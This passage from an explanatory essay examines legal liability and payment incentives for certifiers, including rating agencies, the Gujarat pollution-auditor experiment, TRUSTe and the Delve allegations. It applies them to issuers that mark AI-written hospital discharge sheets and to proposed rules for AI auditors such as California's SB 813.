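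This matters for an issuer whose checks run automatically. Suppose its checking program crashes, but the printer keeps adding "driving warnings checked" to the hospital's discharge sheets. The issuer has then stated as fact something it did not know. If its staff had seen the crash report and left the printer running, a relying party could argue fraud, even if it was outside the small group that can sue for carelessness.

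### When a marked document travels

Errors in most discharge sheets are more likely to cause injuries than financial losses. But suppose the hospital's chatbot also writes notes for an insurer on how long each patient will be off work. The issuer marks each note "dates checked against the surgeon's record" and sends a copy to the insurer, which pays the patient $500 for each week off work. One note gives six weeks when the surgeon wrote two, so the insurer overpays by $2,000. Like the weighers, the issuer knew who would read the note and what payment depended on it.

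The patient may then forward the note to other people. The table shows how a court following American case law might treat each reader.

| Reader who loses money | What the issuer knew | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer that gets the issuer's copy | Its name and the payment | It can probably claim for negligence, as in *Glanzer* |
| One of twelve insurers that the hospital said would use the notes | The group and the type of payment | It can probably claim under section 552, less certainly under Cardozo's test |
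| A landlord who accepts late rent because of the note | Nothing | The landlord probably cannot claim without proving fraud, as in *Ultramares* |

An issuer can clarify its position by naming the intended reader and purpose in the mark, for example "for the insurer's sick-pay decision only". The landlord would then at least know that the issuer had not checked the note for him.

An issuer can still owe a large total if its certificates name their readers. The weighers in Cardozo's case made one mistake about one shipment, but a software fault that added four weeks to 1,250 notes could leave the issuer owing $2.5 million to insurers it knew by name. Cardozo's objection to liability to an indefinite class would not protect the issuer, because this class would be definite. The issuer would need to limit its liability in its contracts.

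### The English view of AI and lost money

English courts have hardly begun to consider such claims. The Law Gazette quotes the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of lawyers and academics led by a senior judge, as saying that courts did not appear to have applied negligence law to AI failures yet. The taskforce tried to predict how courts would decide them, and published its final statement on liability for AI harms on 7 July 2026, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The statement does not bind judges.

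Under the taskforce's January draft, liability for economic harm requires a "special relationship", in which one party has voluntarily assumed responsibility to the other. This will usually involve a contract, though not always, according to Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts*. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability* explains that a developer would generally be liable for a chatbot's false statement only if it knew that an identifiable person or group was likely to act on the statement for a known purpose. The taskforce kept most of its positions in the final version, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). An English judge would therefore probably divide the readers of the sick note much as an American one would.

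A claimant would also have to show whose statement it was. A business that presents a chatbot as speaking for it is probably responsible for what the chatbot tells customers. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, someone who merely passes on text as AI-generated, without knowing or believing anything about it, probably isn't responsible for it. An issuer could not easily argue that it was merely passing on the chatbot's text, because its mark is meant to add a statement of its own.

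Fraud is harder to apply to a machine's statements, because it requires a person who knew the statement was false or did not care. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports the taskforce's view that it is enough if people were sufficiently involved in setting the system's aims and limits or in deploying it, even if nobody reviewed the particular output. This would cover staff who knowingly left the hospital's printer running after the crash, but probably not staff who never heard about it.

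On the statement's reading of the law, an English hospital with a contractual accuracy guarantee like the one Pieces advertised could claim without proving carelessness. A court may also draw inferences in the claimant's favor if the defendant failed to keep records that would have explained the harm, which weakens the incentive to keep as few logs as possible.

The taskforce also thinks that a developer who releases updates to fix known dangers is more likely to have assumed a duty of care. A&O Shearman calls this somewhat surprising, since it could discourage developers from fixing those dangers. But the firm expects developers' fear of causing harm, and of falling below the standard of care if a duty exists anyway, to outweigh that effect. The same reasoning applies to an issuer that updates its table of driving warnings every week.

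### What a rating of AAA asserts

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The borrower is the agency's client and usually pays for the rating, and the investors who buy the debt are the relying parties. AAA, or Aaa at Moody's, is the highest grade. S&P has defined it as an "extremely strong" capacity to pay, and Moody's as "minimal credit risk".

A default does not show that a loan's AAA grade was wrong. If AAA meant a 0.5% chance of default over the life of a loan, about five in every 1,000 correctly graded loans would still default.

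A default is still some evidence that the AAA rating was wrong. If the loan deserved a lower grade with a 4% chance of default, a default would be eight times as likely as under the AAA figure of 0.5%. Several independent defaults would be much stronger evidence, because the chance of three AAA loans all defaulting independently is about one in eight million. But if one market crisis caused all three defaults, an investor learns little more from them than from a single default, unless the agency's mistake was to ignore the possibility of such a crisis.

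Agencies have used this uncertainty as a legal defense. They describe a rating as an opinion about the future, whereas a claim for misrepresentation normally requires a false statement about the past or present. In the United States they also invoke the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Under that defense, an investor who sues over a rating on a matter of public concern must prove more than carelessness. The investor must prove "actual malice", meaning that the agency knew the rating was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

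### CalPERS and the secret portfolios

Both defenses came up when CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, sued Moody's and S&P. In 2006 and early 2007 the fund had put about $1.3 billion into notes from three structured investment vehicles, Cheyne, Stanfield Victoria and Sigma. Such a vehicle borrows for short periods, buys longer-term assets such as bundles of mortgages, and keeps the difference in interest. It has to keep borrowing to repay its earlier lenders. All three had the top rating, and all collapsed in 2007 or 2008. CalPERS said it lost hundreds of millions of dollars and perhaps more than $1 billion.

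The California Court of Appeal heard the appeal in *California Public Employees' Retirement System v. Moody's Investors Service, Inc* (2014) before any trial. The agencies wanted the case dismissed under a state law against lawsuits that stifle free speech. To avoid dismissal, CalPERS needed evidence that could support its claim if a jury believed it. The court found that CalPERS had enough evidence, but did not decide whether the agencies had been careless.

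On the question of opinion, the court applied an exception for experts, similar to the one that had let Hanberry sue over the *Good Housekeeping* seal. Former employees of both agencies testified that the agencies had set requirements for how the vehicles were built and knew things about them that the market did not. The agencies also kept monitoring the vehicles, usually confirmed the ratings once a year and typically charged for this. The court concluded that a rating could be a statement about each vehicle's financial health at the time, as well as a forecast.

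An issuer of output certificates would find it even harder to argue that it was only making a forecast. "Driving warnings checked against drug labels" describes a check that has already been done. "Safe for this patient" is partly a prediction, but the issuer would be making it as an expert who had seen the checker's results when the patient had not.

CalPERS also needed evidence that the agencies had no reasonable basis for their ratings. Its expert, Ann Rutledge, who had held a senior position at Moody's, said the agencies had recognised that a crisis might stop a vehicle from borrowing but assumed it could then sell its assets to repay investors. But a crisis that frightened lenders would also frighten buyers, and 28 such vehicles holding hundreds of billions of dollars in assets might all try to sell at once. In her view, neither evidence nor logic supported the agencies' assumption.

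Her argument shows how a person can attack a statement about probability without proving the probability false. The same approach would work against an issuer that prints "fewer than 1 in 1,900 of these sheets is wrong". The patient might be able to show that the issuer had no reasonable basis for printing this rate because it measured the rate before the chatbot's supplier changed the model, or only on patients who took no opioids.

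The court also considered Cardozo's question about the class of readers. By law, only large institutions and wealthy investors could buy the vehicles' notes, and the offering documents they received included the ratings. One former S&P director testified that these investors were the intended audience. The court held that this group was limited enough for the agencies to owe it a duty of care, even if nobody at the agencies knew that CalPERS in particular would buy.

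CalPERS did not know about the purchases when its outside managers made them. It proved reliance partly through its investment rules, which required minimum ratings. At one manager, the compliance process blocked any trade if a required rating was missing or too low. The hospital could rely on marks in the same way. If its software prints only sheets that carry a mark, the hospital has relied on the mark on every printed sheet, even if no nurse looks at it.

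The agencies also pointed to their disclaimers. One on Moody's subscription website said that users should not rely on any rating in making an investment decision. The court said these warnings did not address the allegation that the agencies lacked a reasonable basis for the ratings. Investors also could not easily follow the advice to do their own research, because the contents of the vehicles' portfolios were secret. In 2009 Moody's chief executive had told Congress that investors in this type of product lacked enough information to form their own views. A line on a discharge sheet telling the patient to verify the advice would have the same weakness.

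### How far free speech protects a certificate

The court did not finally decide whether the First Amendment protected these ratings. It was impressed by a line of federal decisions that included *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank v. Morgan Stanley* (2009), a New York case about notes from Cheyne. The judge there accepted that the First Amendment typically protects agencies when they publish ratings, because ratings are usually a matter of public concern. But she denied it to ratings that had gone only to a select group of investors.

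The California judges found this reasoning persuasive, but the agencies had also posted the ratings on public websites and issued some press releases. The court considered it too early to rule on the defense because how private the ratings were remained a question of fact. It also rejected an argument that a 2006 federal law blocked the whole case. That law prevents states from regulating how agencies work out their ratings, but the judges thought it could still allow a duty not to publish misleading ones.

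In 2012, the judge in the Abu Dhabi case returned to the question of whether ratings are only opinions. The California Court of Appeal quotes her as saying that a rating is "not merely a statement of that agency's unsupported belief" but also a statement that the agency has analysed data and reached a conclusion based on facts. The parties settled in 2013, shortly before the trial.

Under these rules, anyone who certifies AI systems or their outputs is, oddly, more exposed to liability for a false certificate given to a few known readers than for one that could mislead thousands. If a company publishes safety scores for chatbots on an open website, *Ultramares* helps protect it because its readers are an indefinite class, and the First Amendment helps because the scores are speech on a matter of public concern. If it sends the same score privately to one hospital that is deciding what to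 buy, it loses much of both protections.

### The Australian councils

An Australian case did reach a verdict. The Dutch bank ABN AMRO created complicated notes whose value depended on the creditworthiness of large companies, and S&P rated them AAA in 2006. Local councils in New South Wales bought some through a financial adviser and lost more than 90% of their money within about two years. In *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services (No 5)* (2012), Justice Jagot of the Federal Court held S&P, the bank and the adviser liable to the councils.

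Jagot treated the rating much as the American judges had. By assigning AAA, S&P had told investors that it held a certain opinion and had formed it on reasonable grounds and with reasonable care. The second part was false, because S&P had used the bank's model and accepted the bank's figure for market volatility, which was roughly half the true one, without calculating its own. She concluded that no reasonably competent agency could have given the notes AAA.

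The appeal judges upheld S&P's liability in 2014, in *ABN AMRO Bank NV v Bathurst Regional Council*. S&P had not known which investors would buy the notes, but it knew that the rating was meant to persuade people to buy them. The value of the notes on sale also limited what buyers could lose. These facts resolve much of Cardozo's concern about indeterminate liability, at least where each certificate covers a product of fixed value.

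An issuer that takes its data from a client can become liable even when there is no fraud. S&P did, because it used the bank's volatility figure, an important number that it could have checked but didn't. In the PIP case, TÜV Rheinland could at least say that its client had lied to it.

### Settlements, and what agencies do when liability rises

The American cases ended in settlements. In 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to the US Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia over its ratings of mortgage products, and another $125 million to CalPERS. Moody's paid CalPERS $130 million in 2016 and agreed in January 2017 to pay about $864 million to federal and state authorities. In total, CalPERS recovered $255 million from the two agencies, about nine years after the collapse.

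Neither agency admitted breaking the law. But S&P acknowledged, in a statement of facts it signed as part of the 2015 settlement, that its executives had decided when to test and introduce updates to a rating model based partly on how the updates would affect its business with clients.

A certifier facing a greater risk of liability can also refuse to let anyone use its certificate. In July 2010 Congress removed a rule that had protected rating agencies from being sued as experts when a borrower quoted their ratings in its official sales documents. The agencies then refused to let borrowers quote the ratings. Another rule required ratings in the documents for many bonds backed by loans, so sales of those bonds were at risk of stopping. The US securities regulator quickly told Ford's finance company that it would take no action if the company left the ratings out, and later extended this concession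 indefinitely. If lawmakers required hospitals to have marks and made issuers strictly liable for every marked discharge sheet, issuers could put similar pressure on lawmakers.

### Europe's rule for investors

Article 35a, which the European Union added to its regulation on credit rating agencies in 2013, lets investors claim damages from an agency even if they have no contract with it. The agency must have broken one of a long list of rules, intentionally or with gross negligence, and the breach must have affected a rating. The investor must also show that they relied on the rating reasonably and with due care, and that the breach caused their loss. A borrower can claim too, unless its own misleading information caused the breach.

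The requirement of gross negligence makes the investor's claim much weaker than it first appears. Glanzer Brothers and the Australian councils had to prove only ordinary carelessness. The investor must also present accurate and detailed evidence of the breach. Most of that evidence is in the agency's files, and the court has to take that difficulty into account. The European Commission proposed in 2011 to shift part of the burden of proof to the agency, but lawmakers dropped the idea, so investors do not get a presumption like the one against qualified providers of electronic signatures.

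National law decides what counts as gross negligence and how to calculate damages, so the same careless rating could lead to different results in Paris and Warsaw. An agency can limit its liability in advance only if the limit is reasonable and proportionate and national law allows it. Investors can still bring any wider claim that national law allows.

Few investors appear to have used the article, and no large award under it against Moody's, S&P or Fitch seems to have become public. Supervisors have been more active. In 2021, for example, the EU's securities regulator fined Moody's €3.7 million for breaking rules on conflicts of interest, but such fines do not reimburse anyone who relied on a bad rating.

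### Whether the client's money changed the ratings

CalPERS alleged that the agencies had a reason to be careless. An agency earned about $300,000 to $1 million for rating one of these vehicles, compared with about $50,000 for an ordinary municipal bond of similar size. Former employees testified that the agencies were paid only if the notes went on sale, which in practice required a top rating. CalPERS also offered messages in which an S&P analyst wrote of a deal that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it". The judges excluded the messages because nothing linked them to the three vehicles.

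Researchers have looked in several ways for evidence that this motive raised ratings. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds from 1971 to 1978. Moody's began charging borrowers for these ratings in 1970, while S&P charged investors until 1974. While only Moody's charged borrowers, its ratings were higher on average than S&P's. After S&P began charging borrowers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

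The increase in S&P's ratings was concentrated in bonds that promised larger fees and bonds of lower quality, where the temptation to raise ratings was greatest. This counts against the explanation that ratings rose because borrowers who paid also gave S&P better information. The comparison with Moody's also rules out a general improvement in the economy as the cause. Together, these findings are good evidence that who pays can affect ratings, though they come from simple bonds in a small market half a century ago.

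In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) examined 916 collateralized debt obligations, the products at the center of the financial crisis. These products divide the income from a pool of debts into safer and riskier layers. A leading agency often rated a larger share of a product AAA than its own main model supported, and the products with the largest upward adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated products met only the agency's own default standard for AA, one grade lower.

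The agencies generally reply that a model is only one part of a rating. A committee also considers things the model leaves out, such as the quality of the manager, so a difference from the model is not necessarily an error. This is fair, and an agency that merely repeated its model's output would add little. But the products that committees adjusted upwards did worse than the others, which should not have happened if the committees had been using good judgment. The agencies also argue that their business depends on their reputation, and that investors who pay for ratings have interests of their own. An investor allowed to buy only AAA notes can want a generous rating as much as the seller does.

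Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured Debt Ratings*, found that rating agencies gave better ratings to clients that brought them more business, after allowing for differences in risk. This favoritism was stronger for very complex products. Because the study compares how agencies treated different clients, its findings are hard to dismiss as hindsight about a crisis that surprised everyone.

Ratings can become inflated even when every agency is honest, because a borrower can ask several agencies for a preliminary view and then hire the most favorable one. Suppose three agencies each make an unbiased estimate of a bond's grade, with independent errors whose typical size is one step on the scale. The highest of the three estimates will be about 0.85 of a step too high on average. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) made this argument in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* and added that the problem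 grows as products become harder to assess, because honest agencies then disagree more.

A hospital could do the same with checkers, and far more cheaply. The good checker described earlier misses 5% of the sheets that break the rule. If the hospital sends each sheet to three such checkers with independent errors and prints it when any one of them passes it, about 14% of the bad sheets will get a mark. If 1% of all sheets are bad, about one mark in 700 would be wrong, compared with one in 1,940 for a single checker. None of the three issuers would have acted dishonestly, and none would see the problem in its own error rate.

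The hospital might get much the same effect without intending to, if its software automatically resubmits a rejected sheet until it passes, changing only the wording. A single issuer can guard against that by logging every attempt and sending a sheet to a pharmacist after, say, the second rejection. To stop a client from moving between issuers, the issuers would have to share their rejections, or the hospital's insurer would have to demand a full list of them.

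## Whether certifiers paid by their clients report honestly: Gujarat, TRUSTe and Delve

The studies of credit ratings suggest that a client's money can raise a grade, but nobody assigned the payment arrangements at random, so other explanations are possible. Researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat did randomly assign payment arrangements for pollution auditors. They also had other people repeat the auditors' measurements to see how often the auditors gave false reports.

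### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required yearly audits of factories with a high potential to pollute. Under the usual system, the factory chose and paid a private auditor. The auditor had to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney smoke, and report to the state regulator. On paper, the regulator could withdraw an auditor's certification for a false report, and no auditor could serve the same factory more than three years in a row.

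According to Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, an audit report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Textile plants were the most common type, and auditing one properly cost about 40,000 rupees. Auditors charging the lower prices are very unlikely to have taken all the readings they reported. The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement.

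The researchers worked with the regulator on an experiment at 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. They chose at random which plants would move to a new system.

| | Usual system (240 plants) | New system (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee | Negotiable, about 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees |
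| Re-checks | None that the auditors expected | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of readings, without warning |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In 2010 only, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on how well the readings matched the re-checks |

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some plants under the usual system. Auditors at those plants had reported that 93% of readings for particles in smoke were within the legal limit, but only 41% of the colleges' readings were. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a false figure clears the plant without standing out. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

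Under the new system, false clearances fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new one, so better auditors do not explain the difference. The gap between these firms' readings and the colleges' also seemed to narrow, but that sample was too small to rule out chance.

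Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), mostly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank by a third to a half.

The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues say the regulator's penalties are the likely reason. The regulator closed plants, cut off their power or threatened to do so in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times. Honest reports changed behaviour mainly where a bad report had consequences. Similarly, an honest mark on a discharge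 sheet would protect few patients if the hospital also handed out the sheets that failed.

### Which changes made the difference

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and the re-checks together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They had too few plants to test each change separately.

Bonuses for accuracy began a year into the new system. Reported pollution at plants under that system had been falling, but when the bonuses began it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. The bonuses probably made auditors more accurate, but this evidence is weaker than the main result because the researchers did not assign them at random. Re-checks alone may also improve accuracy, since auditors under the usual system reported more accurately after the colleges had re-checked one of their plants.

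Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If auditors were paid more and nothing else changed, they could keep the extra money or pass some back to the plant. If re-checks were the only change, a reputation for leniency would still bring auditors clients. Random assignment alone would not help if the fee did not cover the cost of taking samples. This is a good argument, but the experiment did not test it.

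Gujarat then adopted only part of the new system. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from an organisation that helped fund the research, the regulator began assigning auditors at random and setting their fees in January 2015. As of 2019 it had no on-site re-checks, and its officials read the audit reports instead. Nobody had tested the assignment and fee rules with desk review in place of re-checks. An official who sees only the report would have trouble spotting an invented reading just below the limit.

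India has since extended random assignment to the whole country. Rules that the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) published in August 2025 require it for environmental audits but leave fees to later guidelines. The rules also list audits assigned by the audited company among an auditor's tasks, and it is unclear how that fits with random assignment.

Re-checking discharge sheets would be much cheaper than re-checking factories. Suppose 1% of the hospital's 50,000 sheets a year break the rule, and the issuer secretly stops checking and marks them all. A pharmacist who re-reads 500 random marked sheets should find about five bad ones. If the issuer were using the good checker described earlier, with one false clearance in 1,940 marks, the pharmacist would usually find none.

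If the hospital investigated whenever the pharmacist found three or more, it would catch the cheating issuer 88% of the time and wrongly suspect the good one about once in 400 years. At five minutes a sheet, the work would take about 42 hours a year. It would take 25,000 hours to support a claim that the error rate is below one in 100,000, because that is much harder than catching an issuer that does nothing. The pharmacist would have to use the hospital's own prescribing records, not the data sent to the issuer.

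### TRUSTe and adverse selection

Factories in Gujarat had to be audited. When certificates are voluntary, a certifier can also face what economists call adverse selection. A dishonest company may have more to gain from a certificate of honesty than a company that people already trust. Unless the certifier screens out dishonest companies, they can make up a larger share of its clients than of companies in general.

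TRUSTe, an American company, sold seals that websites could display to reassure visitors about privacy. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites with and without its seal, using automated tests by a company called SiteAdvisor. The tests entered a fresh email address in each site's forms and counted the junk mail that followed. They also installed each site's downloads on virtual computers and looked for spyware.

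Among roughly half a million popular sites, 94.6% of those with a TRUSTe seal were trustworthy by this measure, compared with 97.5% of those without one. Sites with the seal were therefore more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy.

Edelman gives a simple test of whether a seal should make a visitor more confident:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

For the seal to be a reason to trust a site, trustworthy sites must be more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had it, compared with 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it slightly less because of the seal.

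TRUSTe's clients may have done worse because they ran more complicated sites, which could fail the tests in more ways. Edelman repeated the comparison using only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, and sites with the seal were still less trustworthy than those without it. A more serious objection is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe measured different things. A site could send people hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules, so the seal could be accurate even on a site that most visitors would dislike. Edelman replied that visitors took the seal as a sign of good business practices in general. He also disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

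TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's finding when an early version of the paper circulated. It said that about 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to change something first. Both statements could be true without contradicting Edelman, because if unusually bad sites apply, a certifier can turn away 12% of them, improve the rest and still have clients that are worse than average.

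A competing seal from BBBOnLine did better, with 3 untrustworthy sites out of 287. That is too few sites to show that its clients were better than average, but they do not appear to have been worse. BBBOnLine investigated applicants more thoroughly than TRUSTe, which relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. The extra work made BBBOnLine slow. It attracted few clients and eventually closed the programme to new applicants.

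A good enough check can overcome adverse selection. Suppose hospitals whose chatbots break the rule on 10% of sheets buy marks, and hospitals whose chatbots break it on 1% don't. If the checker misses 5% of bad sheets, about 1 in 177 marked sheets is wrong, compared with 1 in 100 unmarked sheets, so the marked sheets are safer. If it misses 10%, about 1 in 89 marked sheets is wrong, and the unmarked sheets are safer.

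TRUSTe told visitors to its website that it recertified its clients every year. In November 2014, the FTC alleged that the company had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The FTC also objected to wording that TRUSTe had given clients for their privacy policies, which described TRUSTe as a non-profit. TRUSTe had become a for-profit company in 2008 but did not make clients update the text.

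TRUSTe settled for $200,000, and the FTC (2015) made the order final the following March. That is less than $200 for each skipped review, whereas Edelman reports that a seal could cost a client up to $7,999 a year. The order bars TRUSTe from misrepresenting how or when it certifies companies, and from giving others wording that misrepresents this. An issuer that gave a hospital the phrase "every sheet checked" to print, and then stopped checking some sheets, could face a similar complaint.

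The FTC's case does not confirm Edelman's finding, because the agency did not allege that the sites TRUSTe failed to review were untrustworthy. Edelman also did not measure how often TRUSTe reviewed its clients.

### The accusations against Delve

Delve, an American startup founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies obtain security certificates. The main one is a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm gives its conclusions on a company's security measures. Business customers often ask for one before they buy software. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve of faking this process for hundreds of clients (deepdelver, *Delve*, 2026).

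The writer claims to work for one of those clients and to have exchanged information with people at others. The post draws on audit reports that the writer says Delve accidentally exposed in a spreadsheet anyone could open. The writer mainly alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions, that the reports were nearly identical from client to client, and that willing audit firms signed them without an independent examination. The writer also alleges that the software offered clients ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place.

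According to deepdelver, Delve's leaders denied everything when clients asked about the leak, and the company blames the accusations on jealous competitors. Deepdelver is the accuser, so this account may not represent Delve's answer fairly.

The similarity of the reports would not by itself prove fraud, because companies that use the same software and standard policies will have similar security measures, and auditors commonly reuse wording. It would be much more damaging if an auditor's conclusions had been written before the client supplied any evidence, as the post alleges. The writer also says that Delve's price fell from $15,000 to $6,000 during negotiations and came to include a second certificate and 200 hours of security testing. Even if the whole $6,000 went to the testing, that would be $30 an hour. In Gujarat, a price below the cost of the work was a sign that nobody was doing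 it, but a startup with $32 million from investors might have been selling at a loss.

Whether or not the allegations are true, the parties in this kind of arrangement have different responsibilities.

| Party | What it tells others | Who can hold it to account |
|---|---|---|
| The platform, here Delve | Its software will get the client ready for an audit | The client under their contract, and consumer protection agencies if its advertising is false |
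| The auditor | It examined the client's security and reached its own conclusion | The client, its professional body, and customers it knew would rely on the report |
| The client | It has the security measures it describes | Its own customers, and privacy regulators |

The auditor's independence matters most here because the client and the platform both benefit from a clean report. The client wants sales, and the platform wants satisfied clients. If the platform also writes the auditor's conclusions, the auditor's signature gives a customer reading the report no additional assurance. The same would be true of a discharge sheet if the chatbot's vendor supplied the checking program, chose the test cases and drafted the verdict for the issuer to sign.

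A client can also mislead its customers. deepdelver admits that their own company adopted Delve's standard policies knowing they were inaccurate, because it had no time to rewrite them. The company also won business partly through a public security page that listed measures it had not taken. If so, a customer who relied on those statements could hold the company responsible without proving anything against Delve or the auditor.

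### Whether reputation keeps certifiers honest

Certifiers who take their clients' money often say that their reputation keeps them honest, as the rating agencies did. A certificate is worth little if people know that its issuer gives them to anyone. But this threat works only if somebody discovers the false certificates, traces them to the issuer and can take business away from it. An issuer that cares only about money will keep checking if

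*qV* > *c*

where *q* is the chance each year that someone exposes it for not checking, *V* is the value of the business it would then lose, and *c* is what it saves each year by not checking. Suppose it saves a dollar on each of the hospital's 50,000 sheets, and exposure would cost it $400,000. The threat works only if the chance of exposure is above 12.5% a year.

At a hospital where 1% of sheets break the rule, an issuer that marked every sheet would mark 500 bad ones a year. Hardly anyone would notice, because many of those patients would not drive and most who did would get home safely. One who crashed might blame the painkiller or himself, and throw the sheet away. If one bad sheet in 10,000 led somebody to trace the error back to the mark, the issuer would have about a 5% chance of being exposed each year, and cheating would be profitable. The pharmacist's 500 re-checks would raise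 that chance to at least 88%.

Even when a false clearance comes to light, it is little help in judging the issuer without a count of all the marks it has issued. The good checker would still pass about 25 bad sheets a year at this hospital. A careful issuer with twenty such hospitals would therefore pass about 500, as many as an issuer with one hospital that did no checking. Anyone relying only on newspaper stories or complaints would think the two equally bad.

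An issuer's honesty also depends on whose good opinion it needs. In Gujarat, an auditor could attract factories by being known as lenient. In a related study, however, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. Some factories evidently valued accuracy, but too few to prevent auditors from falsely clearing 29% of readings. The researchers think reputation may work better in markets with only a few large certifiers, but add that recent American experience suggests even those need oversight.

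TRUSTe's survival is harder to explain, since website visitors had good reason to want an accurate seal. Edelman suggests that some people learn slowly and others never learn. TRUSTe's first clients were reputable companies, and their reputation may have helped later, worse clients. The untrustworthy share of its clients rose from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006, although Edelman had to assume that each site had always behaved as it did when he tested it.

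TRUSTe published reports on complaints, but they gave visitors little help in telling good sites from bad. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a client to change anything. Edelman proposed that regulators publish complaints themselves, and that certifiers pay for their worst errors if they had been negligent.

Reputation should do more to keep certifiers honest where outsiders can check the certificate or the issuer's record, as they can with court citations, Lean proofs and website certificates. A company that receives one SOC 2 report can't see whether hundreds of others have the same text, so if the allegations against Delve are right, only a leak revealed the pattern. Discharge sheets are also private, so an issuer's reputation would depend on someone publishing how many sheets it marked, how many it withheld and what the re-checks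 found.

### What the experiment supports in AI auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes several safeguards against conflicts of interest in outside audits of leading AI companies. Its contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which assess AI systems or other products and might gain work if audits became common. But most of the safeguards would restrict auditors, so self-interest does not obviously explain them.

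| Proposed safeguard | Closest change in Gujarat | What the experiment suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Standard terms that stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor | Random assignment and a fixed fee | It supports removing the company's choice as part of a package, but did not test standard terms that leave the choice in place |
| Payment that makes auditors less dependent on the companies they audit | A central fund | It supports this as part of a package |
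| A body that oversees auditors and can withdraw their accreditation | Re-checks by engineering colleges | It supports this if the body repeats some of the auditors' work |
| Disclosure of financial ties | None | Disclosure alone may do little, since everyone in Gujarat already knew that factories paid their auditors |
| Waiting periods for people moving between auditors and AI companies | None | It provides no evidence |

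The power to withdraw accreditation is not enough unless someone re-checks the auditors' work. Gujarat's regulator already had a similar power under the usual system, but auditors had little reason to fear it when nobody repeated their measurements. The paper also recommends that AI companies, charities, investors and insurers pay for public assessments of audit quality. Those assessments could inform auditors' reputations, provided that the assessors re-examine some of the evidence rather than just read the reports.

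Random assignment would be awkward for audits of whole AI companies because there are only a few leading developers, and an auditor may need months to understand one of them. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about the client is expensive.

It would suit output certificates better, because each check is short and there are many of them. A hospital group or its insurer could send each day's sheets to one of several issuers at random, pay them all the same fee from a common fund and have pharmacists re-check a sample. This would stop the hospital from sending a rejected sheet to other issuers until one passed it. The insurer could also pay a bonus for accuracy, but it would have to count wrongly rejected sheets as errors, or an issuer could earn the bonus by rejecting everything. The main drawback is privacy, because several companies would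 see patients' records instead of one.

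## California and European rules for those who certify AI

California's Senate Bill 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, restricts how AI auditors are paid less than the Gujarat experiment did. A company can still choose its own auditor and pay it directly, provided the fee does not depend on the result. The EU has a stricter system of official certifiers, called notified bodies. Lawmakers designed both systems for checks on companies and products, so an issuer that marks single outputs falls mostly outside them. A separate European law on defective products, which takes effect on 9 December 2026, might still make some of these issuers liable even if they were careful.

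### What California will ask of auditors

The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how it will designate "independent verification organizations". These are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency must consider whether an applicant has qualified staff, manages conflicts of interest and is free of its clients' control. An organisation may charge "reasonable market rates" but may not accept a fee that depends on the result.

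That rule would prohibit the arrangement former rating agency employees described, in which an agency earned its fee only if the notes went on sale. It would not stop a client who dislikes a result from hiring another auditor the next year. The law also does not require anyone to repeat a sample of the auditor's work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. The government agency could add such a requirement, because the law's criteria are a minimum.

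The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. It must consider false statements in audit reports, conflicts of interest, missing records and cybersecurity lapses, among other things. Each organisation must report every year on its methods and any funding changes that affect its independence, though it may black out trade secrets. It does not have to report how often something it approved was later found to break the rules, which is what a hospital choosing between auditors would most like to know.

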